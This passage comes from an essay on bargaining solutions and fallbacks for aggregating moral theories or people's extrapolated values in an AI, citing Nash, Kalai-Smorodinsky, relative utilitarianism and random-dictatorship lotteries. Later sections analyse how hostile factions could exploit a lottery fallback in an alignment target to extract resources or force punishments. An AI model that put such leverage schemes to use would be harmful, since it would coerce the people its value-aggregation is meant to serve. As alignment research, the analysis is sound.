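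A natural fix is to maximize the smallest fraction, then the next smallest, and so on. P and Q then get 0.59 each, as before, and R gets 1. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, credit the economist Yves Sprumont with axioms for a rule of this kind. Treutlein cites a different set of axioms for the many-party case, one of which guarantees each of *n* parties at least 1/*n* of its best possible gain. He finds these axioms much more contrived than those for the Nash solution.

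Treutlein's other objection is to how the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats parties with the same values. Suppose three parties divide a surplus of one unit, and two of them share a utility function, so that whatever benefits one benefits the other. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half of the surplus to the shared values and half to the third party. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared values, because their utility function appears twice in the product it maximizes. If the parties are people's extrapolated values, equalizing fractions therefore takes no account of how many people hold each set of values.

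Weights can make the outcome depend on the numbers again. Peitler mentions a weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution published in 2001. A simple rule of this kind makes the parties' fractions proportional to their weights. If P has weight *p*, the chance of X is then *p*/(1 − 0.3*p*), up to a maximum of 100%. With 60% of the weight, P gets X with 73% probability, and with about 77% or more it always gets X.

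This version is sensitive to how the designer lists the parties. Suppose P has a weight of 60%, but the designer enters it as two identical value systems with weights of 20% and 40%. Identical systems always receive the same fraction, so their fractions can't match the one-to-two ratio of their weights. If the rule instead maximizes the smallest ratio of fraction to weight, only the copy with 40% affects the result. P then does no better than Q, which also has a weight of 40%, and the chance of X drops from 73% to 59%. To avoid this, the designer would have to merge identical value systems first, but it is unclear how to treat systems that are only similar.

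### Two versions of relative utilitarianism

The relative utilitarian solution can handle copies because it adds weighted utilities. Its two versions differ in what counts as zero utility.

In the worst-to-best version, each party's worst option scores 0 and its best option scores 1. If w_i is party i's utility from its worst option, the rule picks the option with the largest value of

p₁(u₁ − w₁)/(m₁ − w₁) + p₂(u₂ − w₂)/(m₂ − w₂) + … + pₙ(uₙ − wₙ)/(mₙ − wₙ)

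The fallback does not appear in this version. The bargaining version, which Pivato and Peitler use, replaces w_i with d_i, so the fallback scores 0. It allows only options that leave nobody below the fallback, and m_i is the best result for i among them.

If the fallback is inaction, both versions use the utilities of P and Q unchanged. With equal weights, we add them, so X scores 1.3, Y scores 1, and a fair coin toss between them scores 1.15. The solution is to choose X with certainty, which gives P a utility of 1 and Q a utility of 0.3.

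The table compares the chance of X under the three rules as P's weight changes.

| Weight of P | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 57% | 0% |
| 50% | 59% | 71% | 100% |
| 60% | 73% | 86% | 100% |

The relative utilitarian solution switches from Y to X when P's weight passes about 41%. At exactly that weight, every lottery between X and Y ties. The rule can still choose an intermediate option if a good one exists. For example, with the original X and equal weights, it would choose W, which scores 1.4. But it never needs to mix two projects to create a compromise.

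*A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) gives a reason to treat the equalizing and adding rules as two ends of a range. Nash's axioms lead to different results if we describe a bargain by each party's sacrifice from its ideal instead of its gain over the fallback. Nalebuff looks for rules that give the same result under both descriptions. When the fallback scores 0 and each party's best result scores 1, any such rule must choose an outcome between the utilitarian solution and the best equal division of the gains. For P and Q, that means a chance of X between 59% and 100%.

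The two versions of relative utilitarianism differ when the fallback isn't everyone's worst option. Suppose the fallback is again an even chance of Y or nothing, worth 0 to P and 0.5 to Q. The worst-to-best version still picks X, which gives Q 0.3, less than it would get without a deal. The bargaining version rules X out, but it ranks all the remaining lotteries between X and Y equally, because any gain for one party on the new scale is an equal loss for the other. Pivato avoids such ties by assuming that the frontier is curved. Peitler lets the rule return several options and uses a tie-break to choose among them.

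Treutlein considers it a serious fault if a rule can leave a party worse off than no deal. In his example, no deal is worth 0 to both parties, and another outcome gives one party −1 and the other 3. The two parties' utilities have the same spread across the four possible outcomes, so rescaling doesn't change their relative size, and maximizing the sum selects the outcome that leaves one party at −1. A rational agent who foresaw this would refuse to take part. The objection is strong for Treutlein's agents, who can walk away, but weaker for moral theories in one person's head, which can't. For extrapolated values inside an AI, its strength depends on whether the designer thinks people are entitled to the fallback.

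### The axioms behind the sum

Peitler's derivation of the bargaining version resembles Nash's argument but reaches a different solution. To apply it to P and Q, first without lotteries, we add an imaginary project X* that is worth 0.3 to P and 1 to Q, the mirror image of X. X* is better than Y for P and equally good for Q, so efficiency rules out Y and leaves only X and X*. The parties' positions are now symmetric, so a rule that treats them alike must select both projects.

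When lotteries are allowed, X and X* remain selected by Peitler's condition that randomizing brings no benefit. Another axiom requires that if two options are both best, any lottery between them is also best, so every lottery between X and X* is selected too, each with a total utility of 1.3. If X* is then removed, each party's best possible result is still 1, so the weak form of independence applies. The rule must therefore keep whichever selected options are still available, and X is the only one. The same steps work for other sets of options and always lead to the highest rescaled sum.

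The symmetry condition here is weaker than Nash's, because it allows a rule to treat two parties alike by selecting both of their favourite outcomes. If two people who don't mind risk divide a dollar, the solution permits every division, including giving the whole dollar to either of them. Peitler admits this may not look fair at first sight, but defends it as giving both people equal consideration, which need not mean equal results.

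The theory of social choice, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, offers support for the worst-to-best version. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of apparently mild conditions. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show that if the preferences cover lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only method that meets weakened versions of these conditions. They explain that the main change is to Arrow's independence condition, which no longer requires collective preferences to ignore how strongly individuals feel. The strength of a preference shows only in comparisons with further options. For example, Q's mild liking for X shows only when X is compared with gambles between Y and nothing.

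Karni and Weymark take a more direct route, starting from a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If individuals and society all obey expected utility theory, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must maximize some weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so Karni and Weymark add an impartiality axiom, which requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between them and nobody else has a preference. They measure the strength of a preference as a difference in the probability of getting a person's best outcome rather than their worst.

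Karni and Weymark acknowledge that the 0–1 scale is already built into that measure. They call it a normative judgment and say it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. The theorem therefore shows what a supporter of the rule has to accept, but it can't persuade someone who thinks more is at stake for one value system than for another.

Other arguments are based on comparing dictatorships. Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how to divide a society's resources and derives a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is one divided by their largest possible utility. Pivato adapts the idea to bargaining by imagining an arbitrator who ranks bargaining rules. The arbitrator prefers a rule that is better for everyone, and keeps the same preference between two rules when each is mixed with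 a third. She also doesn't care which party gets everything if the others are left at the fallback. If her ranking covers all rules, the relative utilitarian solution must rank first.

Pivato's dictatorship is harsher on the other party than letting a value system choose its favourite. P's favourite, X, gives Q 0.3, whereas a dictatorial P under Pivato's axiom leaves Q with 0. If the arbitrator were instead indifferent between the parties' actual favourites, X and Y, she would have to give P's utility only 0.7 times the weight of Q's, and all lotteries between X and Y would tie. The argument therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "equally bad", which has at least two reasonable readings when value systems assign some utility to each other's favourites.

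Pivato also considers people who must adopt one rule for a long random series of bargains, with an equal chance of taking each role in each bargain. For a certain class of random series, relative utilitarianism gives everyone the highest expected utility of any rule that is unaffected by rescaling. I find this the most attractive of the arguments for repeated decisions, but value systems don't swap roles. If Q's second-best options are usually tolerable and P's are usually worthless, Q will lose repeatedly.

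### Expected choiceworthiness with a built-in scale

If the weights are credences in moral theories, the relative utilitarian sum is expected choiceworthiness, with each theory's range as its unit. Philosophers call such a scale structural because it uses only the pattern of each theory's own numbers. Ted Lockhart proposed the same scale for moral uncertainty in 2000. Treating theories as bargainers can therefore lead to the same rule as treating moral uncertainty like ordinary risk.

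This rule avoids the Nash solution's inconsistencies. It chooses X for P and Q whether or not lotteries are available, and an agent has no reason to repeat a lottery after seeing its result. It is also neutral about uncertainty over which theory is true, so it ranks equally the two acts that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use to show the Nash rule's caution. A fanatical theory can't determine the choice merely by assigning enormous stakes, because its range of utilities is scaled to 1 before weighting. However, Jane again gives her whole fortune to deworming, so the rule doesn't produce the split that some people may want from bargaining.

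The result depends on which options we use to measure each person's range of utility. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Under plan *x*, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under plan *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale utilities over these two plans alone, each child's preference counts as 1, and *x* wins by four to one. If the scale also covers possible plans under which each of the other children would die, one extra toy becomes a tiny part of a child's range, and *y* wins easily. Peitler and Schlag provide axioms for scaling over the available options and for scaling over all possible alternatives.

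The same choice determines what the person who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine should do. If each view is scaled over the two dinners alone, eating meat scores 0.6 and abstaining scores 0.4, so she eats meat. Suppose instead that each view is scaled over all the choices she might face, and that a nicer dinner is worth 1% of the permissive view's range, while avoiding meat is worth half of the strict view's range. Eating meat then scores 0.006 and abstaining scores 0.2, so she abstains, as many people think she should.

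MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call a scale narrow if it is set for one decision and broad if it is set across decisions. They prefer broad scales, partly because every narrow one can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. With range scaling, for example, when only two options are available, every theory gives 1 to one and 0 to the other, so the rule becomes a weighted majority vote, which can produce these cycles. Their own broad scale averages over all the sets of options the agent might face, weighted by her prior probability of facing them. This is well defined in theory, but I doubt that anyone could calculate it for a person's lifetime of choices, let alone for an AI's.

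### Range or variance

The range depends only on a value system's highest and lowest numbers. Critics have asked why those two should matter. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, for example, asked why one shouldn't instead equalize the distance from the average option to the best. Adding a terrible option that no party would choose can also change the range.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively recommend variance scaling, which rescales each theory so that all the theories have the same variance. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of its options' values from their mean, so the method uses every option's value. They argue that variance scaling best gives every theory an "equal say". They make that idea precise in two ways and derive several methods from each. Range scaling follows from one of the two under reasonable assumptions, but only variance scaling follows from both.

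The difference is small for P and Q. If we treat X, Y and nothing as the only options and count them equally, variance scaling still chooses X under equal weights, but the weight P needs to win rises from 41% to 44%.

With a huge number of options, variance scaling can let one person override everyone else. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines an AI that rescales the utilities of billions of people to equal variance and maximizes the sum. One of them, Bob, gives the highest utility to exactly one option, perhaps the creation of a particular successor AI, and the lowest to every other. His utilities hardly vary, while those of ordinary people vary a good deal because they have many options close to their best and many close to their worst. Rescaling therefore multiplies Bob's single preference by an enormous factor, and he gets his way even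 if everyone else considers his option the worst possible.

If someone's utilities are spread evenly between worst and best, variance scaling puts their best option about 3.5 units above their worst. With *n* options, Bob's favourite is worth about √*n* units more to him than anything else. Suppose eight billion such people all rank Bob's option last and agree on a different favourite. Choosing Bob's option over theirs would lose them about 28 billion units in total. Bob's gain would exceed that loss once *n* passes roughly 8 × 10²⁰, which is fewer than the number of versions of a plan with 70 yes-or-no details.

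Under range scaling, Bob's preference counts as 1, like anyone else's, and two such opponents would defeat him. Cederborg's case also works against the two other new methods that MacAskill and colleagues examine, which use average absolute distances instead of squared ones. Bob's advantage is even greater under those methods, since it grows roughly in proportion to *n*.

A defender of variance scaling could refuse to count every tiny variation of a plan as a separate, equally important option. That might stop Bob, but the designer would then have to weight the options, and the weights would partly determine who wins. Cederborg doesn't think the problem carries over to moral uncertainty, where a person compares a few actions she is already considering. I would use range scaling for extrapolated people, but I consider the choice more open for moral theories.

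### Do people judge by the product or the sum?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which rule better matches ordinary judgments. They recruited American adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, described three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size, and asked participants to pick the "best compromise". The proposals would shorten waiting or travel times, lengthen lives, or reduce the cost of a medical visit.

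In the interesting scenarios, the product and the sum favour different proposals. For example, one proposal might save two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another saves every group $51. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. Each of four conditions had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers to such scenarios. One condition showed only numbers, and the others added one or both of two kinds of chart.

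| Condition | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 | 37 of 216 |
| With charts (range over three conditions) | 145–165 of 216 | 24–38 of 216 |

Random guessing would give 72 for each. Participants still preferred the product when they saw only a chart designed to make the sum easy to see. They also preferred it to a rule that helps the worst-off group most, and to sums with various penalties for inequality. Participants found the bare numbers hard. When the product and the sum agreed on a proposal, participants in the numbers-only condition picked it in only 56 of 132 answers. Moore and colleagues also ran the test on language models. GPT-4, released in 2023, leaned towards the product too, but that result is now of historical interest.

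The experiment is decent evidence that people don't think of a compromise as the option with the largest total. It is much weaker evidence against relative utilitarianism, because the sum in the experiment used raw dollars, minutes and years. If we rescale the savings in the example, counting $1 as 0 and each group's best result as 1, both proposals score 2, so relative utilitarianism ranks them equally even though one has a clearly larger raw sum. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, in the version that maximizes the smallest fraction, selects the same proposal as the product here, and the experiment did not test it separately.

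The word "compromise" may also have pushed participants towards even-handed proposals, and they might have answered differently if asked what the health department ought to do. Moore and colleagues link the result to resource-rational contractualism, the theory that people use mental shortcuts to approximate what everyone concerned would agree to. They don't assume that participants were multiplying in their heads. The theory was the subject of more than two dozen published commentaries in 2026, and psychologists still disagree about whether moral thinking involves simulating a bargain.

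## A lottery over who decides as the fallback

When value systems cannot agree, they can draw lots and let the winner choose. Under this rule, called random dictatorship, each value system gets its favourite option with a probability equal to its weight. The draw doesn't have to take place to serve as a fallback. Each value system has an expected utility from the draw, and they all look for a deal that improves on those utilities.

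### Negotiating as if chance would decide

This fallback entered the debate through the moral parliament, whose delegates bargain believing that their votes will only set the odds of a lottery. In the version Newberry and Ord prefer, the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, the designer can stipulate that they never learn there is no lottery.

The delegates' false belief that a lottery will decide the outcome protects minorities. If they knew that the largest bloc would win, a bloc with 51% of the votes could ignore everyone else. If they expect a lottery and ten delegates in a hundred vote for a terrible option, the majority sees a 10% risk of that option and has a reason to offer those ten something better. Counting the votes in the ordinary way at the end prevents an option that almost nobody supports from being chosen.

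Newberry and Ord's main example shows that voting under this belief still differs from bargaining with a lottery as the fallback. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare, so they rank the dishes by how much she would enjoy them, with the pie first, then the linguine, then the curry. Thirty also care about the welfare of vertebrates and favour the linguine. Ten care about the welfare of all animals and favour the curry, and twenty object only to pork. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

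But the curry is the worst of the three dishes for the first forty delegates. They would prefer any lottery that gives the pie a chance of winning, so they would never accept the curry in a bargain that needs everyone's consent. The curry can win in the parliament only if the other sixty delegates outvote them together. The lottery fallback therefore gives each party a veto that the parliament does not.

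### What the lottery guarantees

A designer can work out this fallback from the weights and the options alone, without deciding what counts as the status quo or as doing nothing. It also guarantees that no deal leaves any party with less than it would expect from a fair draw.

With equal weights, the draw between P and Q is a coin toss between X and Y, worth 0.5 to P and 0.65 to Q. The coin toss is on the Pareto frontier, so any other option is worse for one of them. Every rule that leaves neither party worse off than the fallback must therefore select the coin toss. The table compares it with the deals the parties would reach if the fallback were inaction.

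| Fallback and rule | Chance of X | Worth to P | Worth to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, any rule that respects it | 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Inaction, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 59% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Inaction, Nash | 71% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Inaction, relative utilitarian | 100% | 1 | 0.30 |

Q does worse in all three bargains that start from inaction, because its tolerance of X weakens its position there. With the lottery as the fallback, Q keeps the benefit of that tolerance. If Q valued X at 0.4 instead of 0.3, the lottery would still be a coin toss and Q would value it at 0.7, whereas the Nash solution from inaction would shift further towards X. The lottery therefore has an advantage when nobody can measure utilities precisely, because the designer needs to know only each party's weight and favourite to set the odds.

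Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the lottery is not well defined if a party has two favourites and the other parties care which one it picks. Suppose R, which values X and Y equally, joins P and Q, and each has a third of the weight. The fallback chance of X is then anywhere from one third to two thirds, depending on what R would do if it won. A coin toss could settle an exact tie. But even a slight preference would have a large effect, since P's fallback would be twice as high if R slightly preferred X as it would be if R slightly preferred Y.

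A party can also gain from having a more extreme favourite. If a project Z that is worth 1.43 to P and nothing to Q becomes available, it replaces X as P's favourite. The coin toss is then worth 0.71 to P and 0.5 to Q. Q loses 0.15 only because P's new favourite is worth less to Q.

### Midpoint domination

Neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution protects the parties' fair chances under every fallback. In the table, both give Q less than 0.65 when they start from inaction. A designer might think otherwise because, according to *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014), both solutions are better for each player, in expectation, than a coin toss over who gets their way. Economists call this property midpoint domination, and Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, list it among five "classical and uncontroversial" axioms.

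The discrepancy comes from what a dictator leaves the other party. De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, defines the midpoint as the average of the outcomes when each player in turn has all the bargaining power. He assumes that a player can always gain a little more by pushing the others down, as long as they are above the fallback. Each dictator therefore leaves the others with no gain, and with two players the midpoint gives each half of their largest possible gain. For P and Q that would be 0.5 each, and both rules give each party at least that much.

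The options open to P and Q do not fit de Clippel's assumption, because P's favourite still gives Q 0.3 and P gains nothing by taking that away. The real coin toss is therefore better for Q than the theorem's midpoint. In a similar example from de Clippel, the fallback is worth 0 to both players, one option is worth 1 to each, and another is worth 2 to the first player and 0 to the second. The Nash solution gives each player 1, while the average of the players' favourites gives the first 1.5 and the second 0.5.

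Where his assumption does hold, de Clippel proves that only the Nash solution satisfies both midpoint domination and the condition that the deal should stay the same if the fallback moves part of the way towards it. This is an argument for Nash's rule, but not for any particular fallback. Value systems often see some good in each other's favourites, so a designer who wants to guarantee them their fair chances has to make the lottery the fallback.

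### A case where both parties can do better

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded quarry with 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest. Partly blocking both shafts kills all the animals, and blocking neither leaves some survivors in each. The person who must choose has equal credence in two theories. Canaries and giraffes have the same moral status under Peter Singer's utilitarianism, but a canary counts for a quarter as much as a giraffe under Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view.

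| Option | Worth on Singer's view | Worth on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

(The paper says that 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive if neither shaft is blocked, which should make that option worth 18 and 9. Those figures would only strengthen the example.)

Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in that theory. Before the draw, the theories' representatives can sign contracts about what they will do if they win. Without a contract, Singer's representative would block shaft B and Kagan's would block shaft A. An even lottery between them has an expected worth of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. If both promise to block neither shaft, the result is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so both should sign.

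That contract is the Nash solution, even if the representatives can also agree on lotteries. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions select it too. Another rule, which de Clippel attributes to Howard Raiffa, reaches it using only coin tosses. The first toss serves as a provisional agreement, followed by a hypothetical second toss between the best improvements each side could demand, and so on. The expected results rise from 15 and 7.5 to about 15.8 and 7.9, then to 15.97 and 7.99, converging on 16 and 8.

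The compromise depends on fairly even credences. If the person has 70% credence in Singer's view, the lottery is worth 17 on that view, so its representative will reject a compromise worth 16. The parties can still improve on the lottery by randomizing between two options. Under the unweighted Nash rule that Kaczmarek and colleagues use, the parties would block neither shaft with 62.5% probability and block shaft B with 37.5% probability.

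It seems better to keep the credences as exponents in the Nash product, although this might look like counting them twice because they have already set the odds of the draw. In this case the exponents would raise the chance of blocking B from 37.5% to 42.5%. Without them, the result would depend on how the person lists her theories. For example, entering Singer's view as two identical theories with 35% credence each would raise the chance from 37.5% to about 42%.

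### When only the lottery is left

In other cases no contract can help. Kaczmarek and colleagues adapt the trolley problem: a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless the decision-maker pushes a man called George into its path. She has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. The first theory's representative wants the chance of a push to be as high as possible, and the second's wants it as low as possible. They have nothing to trade, so the lottery's 10% chance of killing George remains.

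Using each theory's worse outcome as the fallback would not remove this chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, for two theories that disagree about which of two options is better, the weighted Nash solution with that fallback is the same lottery.

Many people find it absurd to let a random draw settle whether to kill someone, particularly when the decision-maker is 90% sure that killing him is wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues are divided, since one finds the lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer an alternative in which the representatives bargain as if the draw were real, and the decision-maker then takes the option with the highest probability. Under this rule, the decision-maker leaves George alone. The rule doesn't change the outcome in the quarry case with equal credences, because the contract already selects one option with certainty.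 If two options tie for the highest probability, either is permissible.

They take this step because they think a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a definite plan. It is much like the vote count at the end of Newberry and Ord's parliament, and it has the same drawback. Suppose P has 60% of the weight. The lottery is worth 0.58 to Q, but taking the most likely option means choosing X, which is worth only 0.3 to Q. The party with less weight loses every conflict in which no compromise exists, so it no longer has the guarantee that made the lottery attractive. This may be tolerable when that party is a theory in which someone has little credence, but it is harder to accept if P and Q stand for 60 people and 40 people who will have to live with the result.

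### Parties that want to harm the others

The most serious objection to the lottery concerns hostile value systems, which treat harming what others care about as good in itself. Cederborg (2023) raises it in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which examines the plan to have a parliament settle disagreements between people's extrapolated volitions. Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. They would trade a small chance of that punishment for a large chance of a milder one.

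The heretics' delegates believe that chance will decide the vote, so they treat even a few votes for the worst punishment as a real risk of it. If that punishment is bad enough, they would rather have the milder one for certain, and most of them vote for it because that is the only way to remove the risk. The milder punishment can itself be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. The votes are then counted in the ordinary way, and the AI punishes nearly everyone. The heretics have accepted the milder punishment to avoid a risk that never existed, because the fanatics had too few votes to win.

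The fanatics' delegates honestly represent what the fanatics want, so a ban on threats would not help. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg adds that a party's influence grows with the harm it wants to do. Someone who wants others to suffer a minor injury can ask for only a minor concession in return for giving that up.

He also explains why the problem is easy to overlook in work on moral uncertainty. A moral theory could in principle demand harm to whatever a rival theory values, but a person trying to act well is unlikely to give credence to both. Among billions of people, however, some are certain to want others to suffer.

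Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital account in 2023. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and everyone else considers hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. If heaven is worth 1 to the others and nothing is worth 0, hell is worth −100. Their fallback is a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

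Getting nothing is worth 0, which is slightly better than the lottery. The 99% would therefore accept a deal giving the hostile 1% all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky writes that such a group could "steal the entire future", and he considers this more than enough reason not to start from random dictatorship.

### What a bargaining rule would give them

The calculation in Yudkowsky's note finds the worst deal that the others would accept, but a bargaining rule doesn't have to select that deal. To find out which deal it would select, we also need utilities for the hostile faction. Suppose the faction values hell for the others at 1, harmless control of all resources at 0.5, and the others' heaven at 0. Suppose also that both sides value resources in proportion to the amount they get. If the others get a share *r*, their utility is then *r* and the faction's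 is 0.5(1 − *r*).

The faction's fallback is a 1% chance of hell, worth 0.01. The weighted Nash solution then maximizes

(*r* + 0.01)^0.99 × (0.5(1 − *r*) − 0.01)^0.01

The maximum is at *r* = 0.97, so the others keep about 97% of the resources. The faction gets 3%, three times what it would get if it only wanted the resources for itself. If hell is worth −*h* to the others, their share is 0.9801 − 0.0001*h*, with a minimum of zero.

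| Worth of hell to the others | Their fallback | Smallest share they would accept | Their share under weighted Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | 89% | 98% |
| −100 | −0.01 | 0% | 97% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 0% | 88% |
| −5,000 | −49.01 | 0% | 48% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 0% | 0% |

The others lose everything only when hell is worth about −9,800. The weighted relative utilitarian solution, in the version that respects the fallback, leaves them with 98% of the resources until about that point, then gives everything to the faction at once. The unweighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the faction far more. It treats the two sides as equal parties, measures their gains only over deals that neither would refuse, and leaves the 99% with only 49% of the resources even when hell is worth −100.

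So Yudkowsky's numbers alone aren't enough to give the faction the future under every rule. But the protection is weak. A value of −9,800 for hell means that the others would prefer nothing to a gamble with a slightly greater than 1 in 9,801 chance of hell and heaven otherwise. If hell means endless torture, many people might turn that gamble down. A powerful AI could also devise outcomes much worse than the hell people imagine, and the worse they are, the larger the faction's share.

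The calculation also assumes that the faction would accept harmless resources in place of hell. Suppose instead that it cares only about punishment and values a milder punishment half as much as hell. Its fallback is still worth 0.01, but it places no value on anything harmless. Every deal that leaves it no worse off than the fallback must then include some harm, such as a 2% chance of the milder punishment. No bargaining rule can avoid this, because under this fallback the wish to punish counts as a claim that the others have to satisfy.

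### Ignoring hostile preferences

Cederborg considers removing the lottery from the parliament, so that the delegates know the votes will be counted in the ordinary way. A tiny group of fanatics would then have no power. But the lottery was there to stop a majority from dominating everyone else. Without it, a bloc of 51% that agreed about everything could do whatever it liked to the other 49%, even if it had only a mild wish to hurt them.

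His preferred fix changes which preferences enter the negotiation. To protect everyone equally, the AI would ignore any preference about a person unless the preference showed concern for that person's well-being or the person approved of the AI taking it into account. In the example above, the AI would ignore the faction's wish for hell and count only its wish for resources. The faction's favourite outcome would then be harmless control. The fallback would give the faction a 1% chance of that, and the others would keep the equivalent of 99% of the resources.

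Cederborg presents this protection as necessary but not sufficient for safety. He also concedes that an AI with this protection would no longer simply do what a group wants. In his example, Dave enjoys cracking his knuckles and wants to keep enjoying it, while everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he doesn't. They all feel equally strongly about this and agree about everything else. An AI that carried out the group's wishes would change Dave, whereas one with Cederborg's rule would leave him alone. Most people would probably side with Dave, but a designer who adopts the rule puts a principle about personal authority ahead of the bargain.

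The rule is also hard to state precisely. An inquisitor may believe that punishment is good for the sinner's soul, and the designer would need an account of well-being to say that this doesn't count as concern. The rule would remove part of a theory on which wrongdoers deserve to suffer, since few wrongdoers would approve. A utility function ranks whole outcomes and has no separate entries for each person, so if a party values its own wealth more when its rivals are poor, there may be no unique way to subtract the hostile part.

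An AI could also hurt people without acting on any preference about them. In one of Cederborg's examples, the milder punishment is to create vast numbers of new minds that a heretic will care about and make those minds suffer. The rule does not require the new minds' approval, so to protect the heretic, the designer would have to count a preference about them as a preference about the heretic.

A value system can gain the same advantage without being hostile, and Yudkowsky's note also covers parties whose aims merely happen to be terrible for everyone else. Suppose 1% of the weight belongs to a value system that wants all matter turned into simple, blissful minds, and the others rate that outcome at −100. The others' fallback is again −0.01. Cederborg's rule would not remove this preference, because it isn't about any particular person. A designer who keeps the lottery therefore has to limit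 what the winner may do to the others, for instance by allowing only improvements on a world without the AI, and that limit is a second fallback.

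## The status quo, inaction or no AI as the fallback

A designer can choose a fixed outcome as the fallback instead of a lottery: the world stays as it is, the decision-maker does nothing, or nobody ever built the AI. These outcomes can be very different and lead to very different deals, though people often treat them as one idea.

### Three outcomes that come apart

Suppose a coastal city has put an AI in charge of its flood barrier and dismissed the human crew. A storm will arrive tonight. Closing the barrier would keep the city dry but push the water onto a salt marsh. One value system gives weight only to the city, and another only to the marsh.

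| Fallback | City | Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| The world stays as it is this afternoon | Dry | Intact |
| The AI does nothing | Floods | Intact |
| Nobody built the AI, so the crew closes the barrier late | Harbour floods | Partly under water |

Under any bargaining rule that leaves neither party below its fallback, the outcome here depends on the fallback. If the fallback is the world as it is this afternoon, no deal is possible, because the AI can't save both the city and the marsh. If the fallback is inaction, the barrier stays open and the city floods, because this is the marsh party's favourite outcome and it accepts nothing else. If the fallback is a world without the AI, the parties settle on something like a late closure, or on a better-timed one if the AI can find one that helps both.

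The term "status quo" is itself ambiguous. It could mean that things carry on as usual. If the AI closed the barrier in every earlier storm, the status quo would then be closing it again, which is the city party's favourite option. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad, 2023) suggests penalizing an AI's plans for departing from the status quo. But he defines it as the course of events "in which no powerful AI systems take any actions", which in the example leads to the flood.

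Inaction and no AI also differ in the longer run. If a newly built AI does nothing, its builders will probably change it and try again, or another group will build a different one. A designer who uses inaction as the fallback therefore has to predict what people would do after the AI did nothing.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention one more fixed fallback, the option that is best on non-moral grounds. For a donor, this might be spending the money on a holiday. Suppose she has 99% credence in theories on which she should give the money away and 1% in egoism, on which she should do what is best for herself. The holiday is the best option under egoism, so any rule that leaves no party below the fallback must select it, however small her credence in egoism.

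Using inaction as the fallback can favour one moral theory in the same way. In the runaway trolley case, inaction means leaving George alone and letting the two strangers die. Even someone who was 90% sure that she should push him would have to leave him alone, because the theory that forbids pushing already ranks inaction highest. Many moral theories treat causing harm as worse than allowing it, so this fallback will often suit them better than it suits theories that judge acts only by their results.

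### What speaks for a fixed outcome

The designer can specify a fixed fallback without knowing what the parties want. Their values determine only how good or bad it is for each of them. Under the lottery, P's fallback improved at Q's expense when the more extreme project Z became P's favourite. If the fallback is inaction, P's preference for Z doesn't change it.

A fixed fallback also removes the advantage that hostile parties get from the lottery, where they have a chance of winning and doing their worst. Suppose the fallback is that nobody gets anything, and both the 1% who want hell for everyone else and the other 99% value it at 0. The weighted Nash solution then gives the hostile group 1% of the resources, however much the others fear hell.

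This protection has a gap, because a deal that leaves nobody below the fallback has to compensate anyone who resents other people's gains. A commenter on Cederborg's work gives an example with nine heretics, one fanatic, a machine that can make twenty cakes, and another that can torture people. Each heretic's utility is the number of cakes they get, minus any torture. The fanatic's utility is his own cakes plus the heretics' torture, minus the heretics' cakes. The commenter points out that everyone gains if the fanatic gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one.

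This split is also the equal-weight Nash solution when the fallback is no cake and no torture. If the fanatic cared only about his own cake, everyone would get two. His wish for torture doesn't change the deal, but his resentment of the heretics' cake gets him nine extra cakes. If he minded each of their cakes three times as much as he enjoyed one of his own, they would get half a cake each.

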